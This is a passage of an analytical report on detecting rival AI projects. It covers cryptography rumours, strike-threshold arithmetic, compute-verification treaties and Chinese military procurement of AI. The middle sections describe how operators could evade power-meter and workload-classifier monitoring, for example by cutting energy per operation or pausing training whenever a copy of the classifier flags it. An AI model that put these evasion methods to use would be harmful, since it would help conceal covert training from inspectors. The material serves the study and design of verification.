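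Rumors began in mid-November. Alex Thorn, head of research at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, traced them through social media, as COINTURK's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı* reports:

- 15 November: an anonymous account had heard that an AI laboratory had broken ECDSA, the signature method that secures Bitcoin. The post offered this as an explanation for falling prices.
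- 20 November: Anthony Leverrier, a researcher in quantum error correction, asked whether somebody had found an attack on Ring-LWE, a problem that some quantum-resistant encryption relies on.
- 21 November: another account, citing a friend's information from inside a laboratory, hinted at a fast method for factoring large numbers.
- 24 November: an account claimed that a laboratory had privately proved P = NP, which would threaten most encryption in principle.

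None of these people said they had seen a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard rumors too, then crossed out his comment and warned readers not to treat it as evidence.

Leverrier's question came closest to a confirmed event. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic announced a method at the end of November that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist them. But the two companies say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December, so an analyst who had confirmed the most credible rumor would have found a different discovery. The ECDSA rumor may still prove partly true, since the companies have not named the algorithms.

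Anyone who connects to a website can also see which type of encryption it uses, so an early switch to post-quantum encryption could have revealed a company's project. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. But this would have been a weak indicator because many organizations were also switching. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

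On 2 December the NSA warned publicly of a "significant threat" from unspecified discoveries. After that, everyone knew something existed, but its capability remained unclear. The NSA told agencies to isolate vulnerable systems they could not fix immediately, but it and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use, yet Britain kept its 2031 target for moving its most important services.

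The best source would probably have been a spy or a hacker inside one of the companies. The security rating that the Financial Times reported suggests that a capable state could have got in, and American officials feared that China might steal the work. It is not publicly known whether any intelligence service succeeded, so the test shows how little open sources revealed, but not what foreign governments knew.

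It would have been hardest to tell whether the findings were being used. Governments already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A state that learned to decrypt them could work through its archive on its own computers without the senders seeing any sign of it. The companies had reported their findings to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A foreign service that found out could not easily have confirmed that the work had stopped.

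VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. CAISI can measure a rival's published models well, but a foreign agency that judged American AI by its published models would underestimate it.

### A missed project and a false alarm

A state watching a rival can miss a real project, for example because it overlooks a powerful new model design, or it can raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines American officials ordering sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips that were meant for a nationwide cloud service. American agencies made both kinds of mistake in 1949, when the CIA expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came and the Air Force then overestimated the Soviet ability to deliver it.

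Reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer projects and attack more innocent ones. A simple calculation shows how it might choose. Let p be the probability that the rival's project is a real bid for dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, D the damage from letting it succeed, and A the cost of attacking, including retaliation. A government that weighs only these would attack when

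p × s × D > A

Suppose D is 20 times A and sabotage is certain to work. The government attacks if p is above 5 percent. Its analysts initially put p at 2 percent. They then see an indicator, such as a company moving chips from customers to internal research, that would appear in 90 percent of real bids and 20 percent of innocent cases. Their estimate rises to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.196), or about 8 percent. The government attacks, although about eleven in twelve such alarms would be false.

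The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If leaders think a rival's superintelligence would be 100 times worse than the attack, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and they would attack before seeing any indicator. If they expect the attack to start a nuclear war, A is about as large as D and they would hardly ever attack. Better intelligence matters most between these extremes. Much of the disagreement over MAIM is therefore about how leaders would compare the two disasters, which sensors can't measure.

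The calculation also applies to Hendrycks and Khoja's main safeguard, an escalation ladder that begins with mild sabotage and becomes harsher if the rival persists. Because a false alarm does less damage when the sabotage is mild, governments would act on weaker evidence, and false alarms would be more common. The rival would then have to decide whether a small cyberattack was a warning or the start of something larger.

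Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness about the threshold can help, and note that cyberattacks have not brought down the US power grid even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would know if the power went out, whereas a state could cross MAIM's threshold without anyone outside noticing, or be wrongly accused of crossing it.

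Fear of being attacked lowers the threshold for a strike further. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so it concludes that it had better strike first. Waiting then becomes riskier for both.

A government that can't see a rival's AI project clearly and doesn't dare to attack it may assume the worst and speed up its own. The rival would see the new data centers and could assume the worst in turn. Some Soviet analysts reasoned similarly about the Space Shuttle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

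### American options if China gets close

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what the United States might do if China neared artificial general intelligence (AGI). It divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The choices differ by phase, but CNAS concedes that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable". A government could then be in the second or third phase without knowing it.

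CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for the most advanced models. It also proposes an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program, said at an online event that the options to prepare for include military strikes on Chinese data centers. He wants the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Setting that standard in advance would be useful, because officials would be tempted to lower it in a crisis.

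The need for a standard is greater because China may not be trying to build AGI the way American companies are. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never. It also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. If CNAS is right, D is smaller than MAIM's supporters assume, and the case for striking on little evidence is weaker.

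CNAS also proposes putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. In May 2026 the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

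## Monitoring training runs from inside the data center

Satellite photographs can show that a data center is large and running, but not whether its chips are training a new model. Governments that distrust each other could find out by letting inspectors take measurements inside. Daley describes how such an agreement between the United States and China could work. Each side would announce in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on chips covered by the agreement, and would let the other side monitor it. An unannounced run of that size would be a violation.

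The agreement would provide warning without limiting either side's progress. Daley thinks both governments might want this if they expect each other to keep developing AI, doubt that a small lead would last, and fear the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to sign, so the agreement is least likely when one side expects the kind of lead that supporters of MAIM fear most.

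### Where to set the threshold

The idea of checking such rules through compute goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that chips log their activity and that a verifier re-run part of the declared training. Later that year, the US government began requiring developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices. That rule lasted until January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Governments that use compute thresholds still depend on companies to report their own figures (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026).

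A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run took roughly 4 × 10^24. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 in 18 days, so the treaty would also forbid larger groups of chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Daley wants only advance notice, which asks much less of governments. He calls the 10^26 threshold a warning indicator and expects negotiators to revise it as training becomes more efficient.

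### Checking one declared run

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a company announces a run of 2 × 10^26 on 100,000 H100s, at a site that draws roughly 100 megawatts. If the chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed, the run takes

- 2 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

If the inspectors report every 90 days, the remaining 32 days leave time for another run of 1.1 × 10^26, which is also above the threshold. The inspectors therefore have to confirm the size of the declared run and account for the chips during the rest of the period.

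Monitoring agencies would start by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that governments could do this immediately by sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Timing future chips' replies to servers around the world might reveal where the chips are, but somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies. Later checks would miss any chips that never entered the inventory, so hidden sites remain a problem for any agreement of this kind.

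The company would also keep a log of what its chips did. In Daley's scheme, national law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and to send narrowly defined reports to a joint technical office. Inspectors could test the log by re-running randomly chosen pieces of it on other machines. If the company faked 5 percent of its log to hide what some chips were really doing, an inspector who re-ran 60 random one-minute segments would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of picking at least one fake segment. If the work could be split among fewer chips without losing efficiency, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run all 60 segments in about 100 hours.

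Deciding whose machines should re-run the work is harder. The company fears that inspectors could use their machines to copy its model, and the inspectors fear that the company could rig its machines to report false results. Scher and Thiergart call a computing center that both sides trust "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side re-run the work on machines it trusts, and that the two sides then compare results under controlled conditions. Researchers still need ways to spot code and data that a company has designed to fool a partial re-run.

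Cankaya's system also records network traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a device that all of a cluster's traffic must pass through, which records a sealed fingerprint of each encrypted message. Inspectors can later pick an output and ask the company to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have produced it. The better the computation predicts the output, the less room the company has to smuggle out the results of other work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a few engineers could build a demonstration version of a similar device in a few months.

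Scher and Thiergart prefer a cruder method for chips that the company says are serving customers. Groups of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be fast enough for text to and from users, but too slow for the large updates that thousands of chips must share to train one model. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing the company's code.

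### What the electricity bill can prove

Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with the work in the log. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a dishonest company could hide from this check. The energy that a site uses is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the energy that each one takes, and E₀ is the overhead, such as cooling and idle chips. A meter gives only E. The company controls r, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and the voltage. It can do its declared work as cheaply as possible, let inspectors assume that the work was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is

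hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + slack in E₀] ÷ r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the most and the least that a declared operation could plausibly cost, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one.

In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, a power meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule that the researchers designed to cheat the meter hid work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. Inspectors can re-run the declared work at a known voltage and clock speed to learn how much power it should have drawn, and under the strictest conditions this reduced the upper limit on hidden work to 5.9 percent.

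If those fractions held for the imaginary site, 41 percent of its rated capacity over 90 days would be 3.2 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the threshold. The strictest limit would leave 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. A company could still exceed the threshold by spreading one hidden run over three inspection periods, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained capacity over time and across sites.

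### When the figures don't match

Some mismatches will be faults. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every bug as cheating, but would not deter cheating if any anomaly could be explained away as a bug. The two sides would need to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures for deciding whether an anomaly was an error or malicious. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) draws a similar plan from the history of arms control, with continuous monitoring as the main layer and on-site inspection for anomalies.

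Challenge inspections also make up for sensors that don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous access to the chips. Governments that want an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than governments that wait.

### Six layers of verification

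*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four coauthors, is the most detailed survey of these tools. They sort the tools into six layers whose failures should have different causes. Any one layer might be enough if fully built, but they recommend using several together.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential checking | Unsolved security problems; states might have to replace existing chips |
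| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips, but the analysis is unproven |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors re-run part of the declared work and use power or similar readings to check for other work | Would fit existing chips, but needs trusted computers and tamper-proof equipment |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
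| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Precedents exist, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and interception | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

States could start using the last three layers with little preparation. Baker and his coauthors think that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Nvidia's current chip security, which it considers better suited to checking a single chip than a full training run by a leading developer.

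The layers that are ready may work worst in the states where an agreement most needs them. Whistleblowers, for example, take a much greater risk in a state that punishes informants than in one with an independent press. The survey discusses ways to protect them, but this layer still depends on their willingness to talk, which sensors cannot replace.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification matters during the 32 days when the company says it is only serving customers, because nobody doubts what the chips are doing during the 58 days of declared training.

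Training and inference use power differently. In each step of training, the chips run the model forward to produce an answer, run it backward to work out how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause in each step to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls roughly once a second. Inference only runs the model forward, and its power use varies irregularly with customers' requests. Three experiments from 2026 tested ways to tell the two apart at different distances from the chip.

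| Study | Where the readings come from | Test data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe around the chip's power cables, 10 million times a second | 930 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
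| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the whole site, at least twice a second | Simulated power records | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% detected after a day |

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises for training and then taught their classifier to recognize them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier. One trick was to train only while the copy did not flag the activity, and to switch to other work whenever it did. Such tricks escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time until the researchers retrained the classifier on them. After that, it recognized new tricks of this kind 43 to 87 percent of the time, as the table shows. Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier recognized at least 99.6 percent of it.

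The sensors in this experiment report through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could send false readings or replay old ones. The method needs chips that prevent this, and nobody makes them yet. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem with a probe that the inspector owns. They could recognize training because the update at the end of a training step causes a short, deep dip in power. They tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect mixed a little training of a small set of added parameters into a lot of inference. However, every recording of training in the study contained at least one complete update. An inspector who recorded five seconds of a run that updated less often might see no dip.

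A meter for a whole site is the easiest to install, but its readings are the hardest to interpret because they combine thousands of chips and many jobs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training with a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts. They simulated eight disguises, and only large random changes in the amount of work per step were very effective against the method. The best version of this disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the researchers still detected 87 percent of these runs, but most of the rest would have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted. In a trial with a small model, the disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93 percent.

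A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, applied every five minutes, would raise about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and his colleagues therefore combined the results into one verdict with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. That rate holds only if real inference resembles their simulation. They built the inference half of the simulation themselves and had not compared it with measurements from a real site.

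The rhythm can also appear or disappear for innocent reasons. Bulk jobs that process a fixed list of requests can produce a similar pattern. A battery between the chips and the meter could remove it, and grid operators have reason to want one because a large site's power can fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover as quickly, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). A company that installed batteries to protect the grid would look the same as one using them to hide training, unless inspectors put a second meter on the chips' side.

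### A medical model and a military one

None of these experiments tried to separate civilian training from military training, and there is little reason to think the readings could. A model learning from chest X-rays goes through the same forward, backward and update steps as one learning from pictures of missile launchers. Rahman and Tajdari present this similarity as an advantage, because their classifier can tell whether a chip is training without access to the data or the model. But it also keeps an inspector from learning what the training is for.

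A meter might show that a job is fine-tuning, which would be a hint about its purpose. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, fine-tuning has a slower rhythm and deeper dips than pre-training, although the ranges overlap. An inspector who suspected fine-tuning would still need to see the training data to judge what the model was for. Sonar recordings, for example, would be hard to explain as medical research, but most companies and armed forces would refuse to show their data.

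The agreement might not cover that stage. Baker and his coauthors limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller projects. An army could fine-tune an openly declared commercial model on far fewer chips without having to report it. Inspections inside the data center therefore give much better evidence than satellites can of whether a training run exists and how large it is, but they add little about how the model is used.

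### What the measurements give away

Inspectors at the imaginary site would learn much more than the size of one run. According to Daley, they would learn how fast a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. They could infer the pace of a laboratory's experiments from a series of totals alone, and records of failed chips would show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also keep the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

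Inspectors' sensors could also be used for theft unless someone limits what the sensors record. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical measurements to recover a neural network's design and even its parameters. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from the way a model divides work among its parts.

The disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe in *Dual Use Deception* can also reinforce itself, according to Daley. A state that fears spying hands over less data. Its rival then becomes less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state use those doubts to demand stronger proof, as opponents of a test ban did in 1963. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis software speeds up the cycle because it finds secrets in the data as well as violations.

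Daley offers this as an argument from history, and some of the new research fits it. Power readings alone could miss a large hidden run. Re-running the declared work reduces how much can be hidden, but it exposes far more than a power meter does. Other results are more encouraging. A site meter needs only two readings a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. Collecting less data leaves less to steal, and in these cases it weakened detection only slightly.

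Daley's remedy is a design rule he calls filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they come across, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement starts, experts would test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other sources. Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state. He admits that no rule can limit what a rival's spy agencies infer from other sources.

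Cryptography may help through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peigné and colleagues argue that developers could produce one for a leading-edge training run. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is also optimistic that new tools can make rules on AI credible without exposing secrets. But Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a "hollow" model used few resources to pass a zero-knowledge check of inference. Even with a perfect proof, governments would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Daley wants experts from both sides to test for weaknesses together, under assumptions agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot cite each newly imagined trick as a reason to reject the agreement.

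Governments may settle for limited monitoring. According to a second analysis from Uppsala University (2026), reporting duties and automatic triggers will likely carry over from arms control to AI, but deep access to systems and training data will be much harder to introduce and justify.

### Rules about behavior

If inspection is so costly, states could leave training alone and make rules about what AI does. Arms control has included both kinds of rule. CNAS (2022) distinguishes agreements that deny states a technology, ban a weapon or limit its numbers from agreements that restrict its use in war. Vaynman and Volpe favor rules on behavior for AI, and Péczeli (2024) recommends that arms control manage competition in new technologies without limiting their development. Fujimoto and Benz describe a milder option, in which states tell each other about their military AI research without agreeing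 to any limits.

How much a late response matters depends on the harm. If an autonomous drone attacks a forbidden target, the victim can identify the violation and respond, which may discourage the next one. A state that reads its rivals' encrypted messages might leave no sign, so a ban on this would be nearly impossible to enforce. If a superintelligence gave one state a permanent advantage, nobody would be able to respond.

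Daley points out that detecting a training run after somebody has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning. The power experiments are encouraging because a day of observation is short compared with a run of several weeks, so a state that trusted the result could object before the model was finished. But it could object only to runs above the threshold, and it would not know from the monitoring what the owner meant to do with the model.

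States could adopt both kinds of rule, since they deal with different dangers. A threshold protects against surprise from a very large project, while a rule on behavior applies to any model, however small, as long as the forbidden act is visible and the victim can survive it.

Vaynman and Volpe have since suggested changing the technology to make its military uses visible. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards for military AI, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to earn higher prices from governments and to avoid losing access to markets. The plan would give military AI a distinct signature, but a state could still run a secret project on ordinary civilian systems. Missiles and space rockets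 became distinct during the Cold War because they needed different hardware. Military and civilian AI can often run on the same chips, so any difference between them would last only as long as governments chose to maintain it.

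## Commercial AI in military service: imagery firms, procurement records and drones

An army that buys its AI from commercial suppliers does not need a large training run of its own, so inspectors in data centers would learn little about it. But the army has to find suppliers, tell them what it wants and pay them, and some of this happens in public. During the Iran war of 2026, two Chinese startups advertised their AI analysis of American forces. They used commercial data and methods, but their certificates, their customers and what they published were signs of a military purpose.

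### Two startups in Hangzhou

MizarVision, founded in 2021, posted satellite images of American forces in the Middle East in the days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations*, the company counted 11 F-22 stealth fighters at an Israeli air base about a day before the attack. It also used flight-tracking software to follow an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the waters where the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln was operating.

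MizarVision has about 200 employees and no satellites, and uses data from the European Space Agency and six private Chinese operators, according to Verkkouutiset's *Kiinalaiset satelliittikuvat näyttävät USA:n asevoimien ryhmitystä lähes reaaliajassa*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that some images also seem to come from Airbus and the American company Vantor, although Vantor says it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. MizarVision adds software that finds and labels aircraft, ships and missile defenses. A program that counts fighters on a runway works much like one that counts airliners, so an outsider could not tell from the images or the software that the customer was an army.

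Jing'an Technology, founded in the same city and year, began with civilian software for controlling the drones and robot dogs that patrol cities. By May 2025 its founder was calling it a defense technology company, according to Kharon, a firm that researches companies' ties to sanctioned organizations. Its Jingqi system gathers data on aircraft, ships, satellites and military bases.

After the first strikes on Iran, Jing'an announced that Jingqi had intercepted radio conversations between American B-2 stealth bombers. Aviation enthusiasts had posted the same recording a day earlier. B-2 crews use radio during takeoff and landing, when hobbyists can listen too. Jing'an also claimed to have reconstructed a bomber's flight home, but Joseph Wen, who studies the Chinese military using open sources, thinks the company probably based the route on an earlier American operation. Jing'an deleted the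 post and later published a version without the B-2 claims.

### The evidence for state direction

MizarVision holds a certificate required to supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that the state owns part of the company. Jing'an lists the PLA and the state-owned arms maker Norinco as clients. One of Jing'an's vice presidents is a former officer of the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, and a state investment fund owns a minority stake in the company.

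Beijing also had reasons to want the posts. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the Inquirer that the state can benefit from private companies while disclaiming what they do. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence wanted some good publicity after failing to foresee the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. David Lin, a former State Department official, said China's government is normally very sensitive about military publicity, so Jing'an must have thought it safe to boast.

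Each of these signs also has an ordinary explanation. The certificate allows a company to sell to the army but does not give the army control of it. Local governments across China subsidize startups, and a young company looking for investors has reason to exaggerate. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, thinks the support Jing'an received shows that it is good at dealing with governments, not necessarily that its technology is good. The deleted post is evidence against a planned campaign, although officials may have stepped in after they saw it. Verkkouutiset found no direct evidence of a state role in MizarVision's work.

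There is good evidence that both companies want military customers and that Jing'an has them, but much weaker evidence that anyone in the government told them what to publish. Many of China's more than 6,200 AI companies seek public money and military contracts, so these ties do little to show whether a company follows government orders or only receives subsidies.

JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery of US assets* reports that when the US State Department imposed sanctions on 8 May, it accused MizarVision of publishing images of American activity, a Beijing company called The Earth Eye of supplying images directly to Iran, and Chang Guang Satellite Technology of photographing American bases at Iran's request. Iran later attacked several of the sites that MizarVision had shown. The attacks alone are weak evidence that Iran used the company's images,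 because large air bases are easy to find and Iran had other sources. However, IBTimes UK reports that US defense intelligence believes Iran did use MizarVision's data.

Chang Guang's own documents reveal more than MizarVision's posts. In July 2025, its researchers published a paper on CGEarthEye, a model for analyzing satellite images that they trained on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. The paper describes general tasks such as detecting objects and spotting changes between images. But in a stock exchange filing, the company called its target-detection technology "a critical component in building a global database of key military targets", according to Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases*.

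The same case shows how easily a true document can support a doubtful conclusion. *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought a satellite from a Chinese company after its launch and may have used it to prepare a strike on a Saudi air base on 14 March. Headlines later said that Nvidia chips had trained the AI for that satellite. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* notes that the AI model, CGEarthEye, does not run on satellites and that no published evidence shows Iran received it.

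### What the Chinese military buys in public

The PLA often publishes a request for proposals when it wants to buy something that is not secret, and it publishes an award notice after choosing a supplier. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices related to AI from 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The notices list 1,560 winners. They looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries together with their parent organizations.

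Of those 338 suppliers, 243 reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, although state-owned companies won the most valuable ones. Commercial companies with PLA contracts are therefore not unusual. The ownership figures are less reliable than they look because they rely on companies' own reports. The most successful supplier in this group, iFlytek Digital, once belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The parent sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

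Requests for proposals reveal more about purpose than award notices do, because bidders have to know what to build. They can also show military uses that a company selling image recognition might never mention. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Others were for software that predicts unrest from news and social media, or for tools that make or detect deepfakes.

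Several groups have used such records to follow the military's adoption of DeepSeek's models, which the company made freely available:

- Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the intelligence company Recorded Future, counted more than 150 references in purchasing documents by late May 2025, some of them to the same document.
- Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders from that year and its rival Qwen, made by Alibaba, in one.
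- Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of separate documents from a six-month period in 2025.

The counts differ because the researchers counted different things and probably saw different sets of documents. The researchers agree that the PLA took up DeepSeek within weeks or months of the releases that surprised Washington.

The requests range from office work to combat. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that in August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models in studies of how objects appear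 to radar and infrared sensors. Sixteen chips is far fewer than a frontier training run uses, but the notice identified the buyer, the models and the research.

Even when the buyer is known, the purpose can be unclear. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military and defense-industry purchasing records, but only three likely purchases for intelligence work and fifteen possible ones that she could not confirm. One of the three was a system to search the internet for early signs of infectious disease, which an army could want to protect its soldiers, detect a biological attack or help a civilian health service. Another tender called for a tool that used an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the buyer probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but this is uncertain because other developers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's format.

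### Papers and patents

Military researchers' papers and patents often describe methods that tenders leave out. In October 2024 a research institute belonging to Norinco applied for a patent on a military language model. The institute started from ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and trained it further on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals, maps, weapons data and public sources. The application also includes model instructions for roles such as battlefield analyst or commander. Outsiders know about the further training and the instructions only because the institute sought patent protection, and both show a military use that the general-purpose model alone would not.

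*China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes a paper on an AI agent that picks tools for analyzing satellite images and works around obstacles without human help. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which military-linked researchers trained their own models on the answers of American models. In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to get one that could run inside military networks.

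Researchers are sometimes more candid than sellers about what their models can do. In June 2024, a group that included PLA scientists described adapting Meta's Llama for open-source intelligence. They claimed the adapted model could support commanders, but warned that existing language models invented too many facts to be used directly for this work. The contractor DataExa, by contrast, advertises that its military model serves over 70 applications. Haver did not test such claims and advises skepticism, because sellers have reason to exaggerate.

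### What the records leave out

Both collections, from Georgetown's CSET, contain only public documents. The 9,000 requests include no major weapons systems, and many are for small, short projects. The award notices that give a value total about $535 million, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues are also missing a set of notices from early 2023, so they can't say exactly how fast purchases grew.

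The gaps in the public procurement record are systematic. The PLA publishes detailed requests partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. Once a company has done well on a public contract, it may get further work by private invitation. A project could therefore disappear from the public record because it succeeded, leaving outsiders with a record of early experiments. An analyst who saw no follow-up contract might wrongly conclude that the army had lost interest.

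Records can also disappear after publication. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so other scholars cannot easily check their interpretation. The Chinese military can learn from such studies what to keep private. It could also publish misleading records. PLA researchers worry that foreign agencies will use generative AI to plant fake technical documents, and Haver warns Western agencies to prepare for the same tactic.

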